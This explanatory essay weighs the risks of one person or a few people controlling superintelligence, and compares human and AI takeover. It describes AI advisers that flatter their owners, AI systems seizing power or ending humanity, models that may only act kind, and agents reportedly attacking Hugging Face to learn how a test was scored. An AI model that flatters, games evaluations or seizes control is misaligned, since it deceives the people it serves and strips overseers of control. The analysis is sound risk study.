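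His main worry is a ruler who is extremely sadistic or lacks empathy. He thinks fewer than 1 per cent of people are like this, but that they are overrepresented among the powerful. In the earlier example, a trait doubled a person's odds of promotion at each of five steps. If 1 per cent of people at the bottom have the trait, about 17 per cent of those at the top do, and a starting share of 0.1 per cent rises to 2 per cent. His range is therefore a reasonable guess at the share of potential rulers who are malevolent, although such people may have a larger advantage than in the example, or none.

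The estimate looks too low if it is meant to cover all very bad outcomes. The optimist himself lists ways a decent ruler could do enormous harm, such as by permanently refusing to believe that conscious AI systems can suffer. His two ranges also add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for a world that is comfortable but stagnant or unfree. He thinks such worlds would not last, because the ruler would eventually get bored or curious and choose something better.

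Having more time does not by itself make a good outcome likelier. Suppose that in each year there is a chance *g* that the ruler settles permanently on a good arrangement and a chance *b* that she settles permanently on a terrible one. The chance that she eventually ends up with the terrible one is

*b* / (*g* + *b*)

If *g* is 1 per cent and *b* is 0.1 per cent, the risk is about 9 per cent, and ten thousand more years of reflection would not reduce it. To keep the risk at or below 10 per cent, good permanent choices must be at least nine times as likely as terrible ones.

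Some terrible acts are permanent whether or not a ruler intends them to be. This matters even if the optimist is right to doubt that she would choose to do anything permanent, since that would limit her freedom to change course. She can't bring back a people she has killed, and she may not be able to restore a language or religion she has wiped out, though she can stop a generous programme next year. If bad decisions are harder to undo than good ones, a ruler who keeps changing her mind is more dangerous than one who doesn't.

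### Flattering advisers and sincere beliefs

The optimist expects the ruler's AI to correct many of her mistakes. Current AI models often flatter their users, largely because companies train them to give answers that people like. The optimist doesn't expect this to last. A superintelligence has to tell truth from wishful thinking to invent anything or plan well, so he thinks it would flatter the ruler only if she asked it to. She would remember asking, whereas people who deceive themselves in the ordinary way usually don't notice they are doing it.

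This argument confuses knowing the truth with telling it. A courtier may know that the king is wrong and not say so, and the cleverest courtiers are often the best flatterers. If a company trains a superintelligence to please its owner, greater intelligence could help it please her without her noticing. The optimist also concedes that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this tendency could lead a ruler to openly ask for flattery.

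A ruler who controls a superintelligence could even have it be honest where she wants honesty and flatter her everywhere else. She needs accurate advice about whether a bridge will stand, and she will soon find out if she doesn't get it. But nothing similar would alert her if her AI wrongly assured her that her subjects deserve what she does to them. Such an AI would have prevented the Soviet meat disaster without objecting to the labour camps.

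The pessimist thinks that rulers will not accept an AI that second-guesses them, and cites the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on Claude. That dispute was about whether a model could refuse a task, not whether it would give honest advice. An obedient AI can tell its owner that an order is cruel and then carry it out. But someone who has fought hard to stop her AI from refusing orders might well get tired of its objections.

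Even sincere concern can do harm. The pessimist imagines a ruler who wants the best for everyone and is certain that she knows what it is. She might put gay people through conversion therapy, or try to create a new kind of citizen, as the Soviet Union did. The formula doesn't capture this problem, because *w* is the weight she puts on other people's welfare as she sees it. A ruler with a high *w* and a false belief about what is good for people could be worse than an indifferent one, who would at least leave them alone.

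The optimist expects most people who reflect for long enough to reach roughly the same view, which would favour everyone's freedom and happiness while reserving a large amount for their own projects. He counts a future locked into traditional values, with everyone happy, as a fairly good outcome. One reader compared his confidence to that of a Christian who can't imagine anyone living for ever without eventually trying God. Even an AI that never disobeys could, through its own leanings, greatly influence what the ruler orders it to do. If she asks how to live a fulfilled life, one model might steer her towards helping strangers and another towards Confucianism, and she might sincerely agree with either.

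Having more rulers would reduce the risk that everyone has to live by one person's mistakes. *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many people should hold power if the aim is a future close to the best possible. It suggests roughly 10,000 to a million people, as different from one another as randomly chosen humans are, and its overall best guess is higher. It concludes that coups by small groups are an especially important kind of power concentration to prevent. Larger numbers help because, if only one person in a hundred recognises some important moral truth, a single random ruler has a 1 per cent chance of recognising it, while a random group of 500 has a 99 per cent chance of including someone who does. That person would still have to persuade the others or have enough power to act alone.

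### Several rulers in competition

Suppose instead that ten people each control a superintelligence. The generous ones could then help people whom the others neglect. Some defenders of the small-share argument rely on this, imagining that a few kind owners would set up large sanctuaries where ordinary people could live well, using too few resources for anyone else to bother opposing them. The pessimist doubts that all the poor would end up in the sanctuaries, because each ruler would have her own territory and subjects, and the cruel ones might not let theirs leave.

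Rivalry could also remove generous rulers, because what they spend on their subjects can't go to weapons or new factories. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* argues that people with early access to powerful AI may fight over resources, and that such a contest selects for people willing to do whatever it takes to win.

How much this matters depends on the size of the gift. Suppose that two rulers start with the same number of machines, which can double every year. One keeps all the new machines, while the other gives away 10 per cent of them, so her total grows by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2. After 20 years the selfish ruler has 2.8 times as many machines, and after 45 years ten times as many. But if the generous ruler gives away only 1 per cent, she is 5 per cent behind after ten years, and her rival needs about 460 years to get ten times ahead. A ruler may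 therefore be able to give away a little without falling far behind, even in a long race. Even a small gift becomes dangerous, however, when a small lead decides a war, or when each ruler fears that it might.

A patient and caring ruler could also give nothing until she had won and then be generous. That would be sensible if nobody died in the meantime. But nobody could tell it apart from indifference, and she would find a new reason to wait whenever another rival appeared.

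The optimist and the pessimist disagree most about how long such a contest would last. The optimist expects it to be brief, because rivals who keep building weapons must eventually use them or reach a stable balance. The pessimist thinks that competition can use up any amount of wealth. If he is right, the sacrifice *c* that helping requires never falls to almost nothing while rivals remain, because anything given away makes defeat more likely. The optimist prefers a single ruler partly because he also worries about competition, which brings back the fear and greed that he blames for past cruelty.

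### A superintelligence for everyone

The pessimist would rather give AI to many people, so that nobody has to rely on a ruler's goodwill. The optimist thinks this would be even more dangerous. He compares advanced AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb, because its owner could use it to invent new weapons or build a better AI. Someone who struck first might defeat everyone else, and the most vicious people would have the fewest scruples about striking first.

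If a billion people had such an AI and one in a billion tried to cause a global catastrophe each year, there would be about one attempt a year. If defences stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding within 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. To keep that chance low, the defences would have to be extremely good against every kind of weapon, including kinds nobody had yet thought of.

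The pessimist replies that defences improve as well. Someone else's AI can find a cure for a virus made in a basement, police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a government's much larger AI can block a cyberattack. He expects ordinary people's AI to be useful mostly for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to the powerful, and useless for threatening the world.

If governments have AI that can stop anything a private citizen tries, they can also stop citizens from resisting, so the pessimist can't easily count on both prevention and resistance. The optimist makes this point, and adds that reliable prevention would require watching everyone, which would itself concentrate power. The pessimist's best answer is that resistance can be worthwhile even when it can't win, because it makes oppression harder, and a ruler who is only slightly inclined to oppress people may not bother.

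Their choice between one ruler and a billion owners leaves out arrangements in between. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI models with company restrictions they can't remove. A similar arrangement could continue, with elected bodies instead of companies deciding what the AI may do. People would then share control of one system, whereas the optimist objects to giving each person a separate, unrestricted one. He says that a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, and a group under democratic direction much better still. He also supports wide access to today's models, as long as they can't threaten humanity's survival.

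He prefers few owners partly because the more people build powerful AI, the more likely it is that one of them builds an AI that obeys nobody. That danger has nothing to do with human character, and without it, he says, he would be undecided between few owners and many.

### A human takeover or an AI takeover

Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He leans towards thinking that a human ruler would be worse than a superintelligence that seized power for itself, though many people assume the opposite.

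Davidson starts from the idea that evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and that ordinary life often still does. AI companies can choose what behaviour to reward and can watch a model much more closely than a parent can watch a child. He found the models of the time kinder and more honest than most people, and he expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

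A human or AI that seized power would not be a random pick from all humans or AIs. An AI that seizes power has not turned out as its makers intended. Davidson points out that we know roughly how much human values vary and much less about what an AI's might be. This could make the AI that seizes power worse than the human who does, even if AI is nicer on average. Suppose that niceness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI because we are less sure of its values. If only those below −2 would seize power, the humans who do so average −2.4 and the AIs −3.6.

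Davidson thinks that this overstates the danger from AI, because whether an AI seizes power depends more on whether it respects rules and other people's authority than on how good its goals are. A model could care a great deal about human welfare and take over to promote it. If niceness had no effect on which AIs took over, those AIs would still average 1. Humans who seize power are probably self-obsessed and manipulative, and some would enjoy revenge or cruelty, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to torture anyone. Davidson also expects that an AI clever enough to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human, although a human who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

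He raises several of the objections himself. A person who lied and bullied her way to the top has less reason to hurt anyone once she is secure and surrounded by abundance, which is close to the optimist's view of secure power. Companies may also come to train AI mostly on automated tasks that reward finishing the job and seldom reward kindness. A model with the resulting drives might fill the universe with something no human would value. OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, which suggests that he was right to worry about this and too confident that companies could reward only good behaviour.

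Readers replied that today's models may only be acting kind, like an actor playing a kind man, and that their current behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with absolute power. Davidson told one of them that he would expect the AI model Claude to stay nice even to someone it had complete power over. Experimenters could partly test this by convincing a model that it had taken over the world. But a much more capable model might see through the deception, or might have different values.

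The most important objection to Davidson's view is that an AI takeover is more likely to kill everyone. Hardly any human wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, such as their love, respect or fear. Even a tyrant needs subjects, which an AI may not. Defenders of Davidson's view reply that a ruler could replace human company with AI companions who were funnier, kinder and more obedient than any person. That is possible, but a ruler who wanted to stand above real people would find AI companions a poor substitute, so her desire for dominance could keep her subjects alive but miserable. Survivors would also have some chance of a better ruler later.

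The comparison then depends on how much worse than death life under the worst human ruler could be. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a human takeover has a 5 per cent chance of leading to endless mass torture and otherwise goes well. The human takeover is worse only if such torture would be more than ten times as bad as extinction. Many people would think it is, and they have particular reason to care whether the person who takes over is a sadist.
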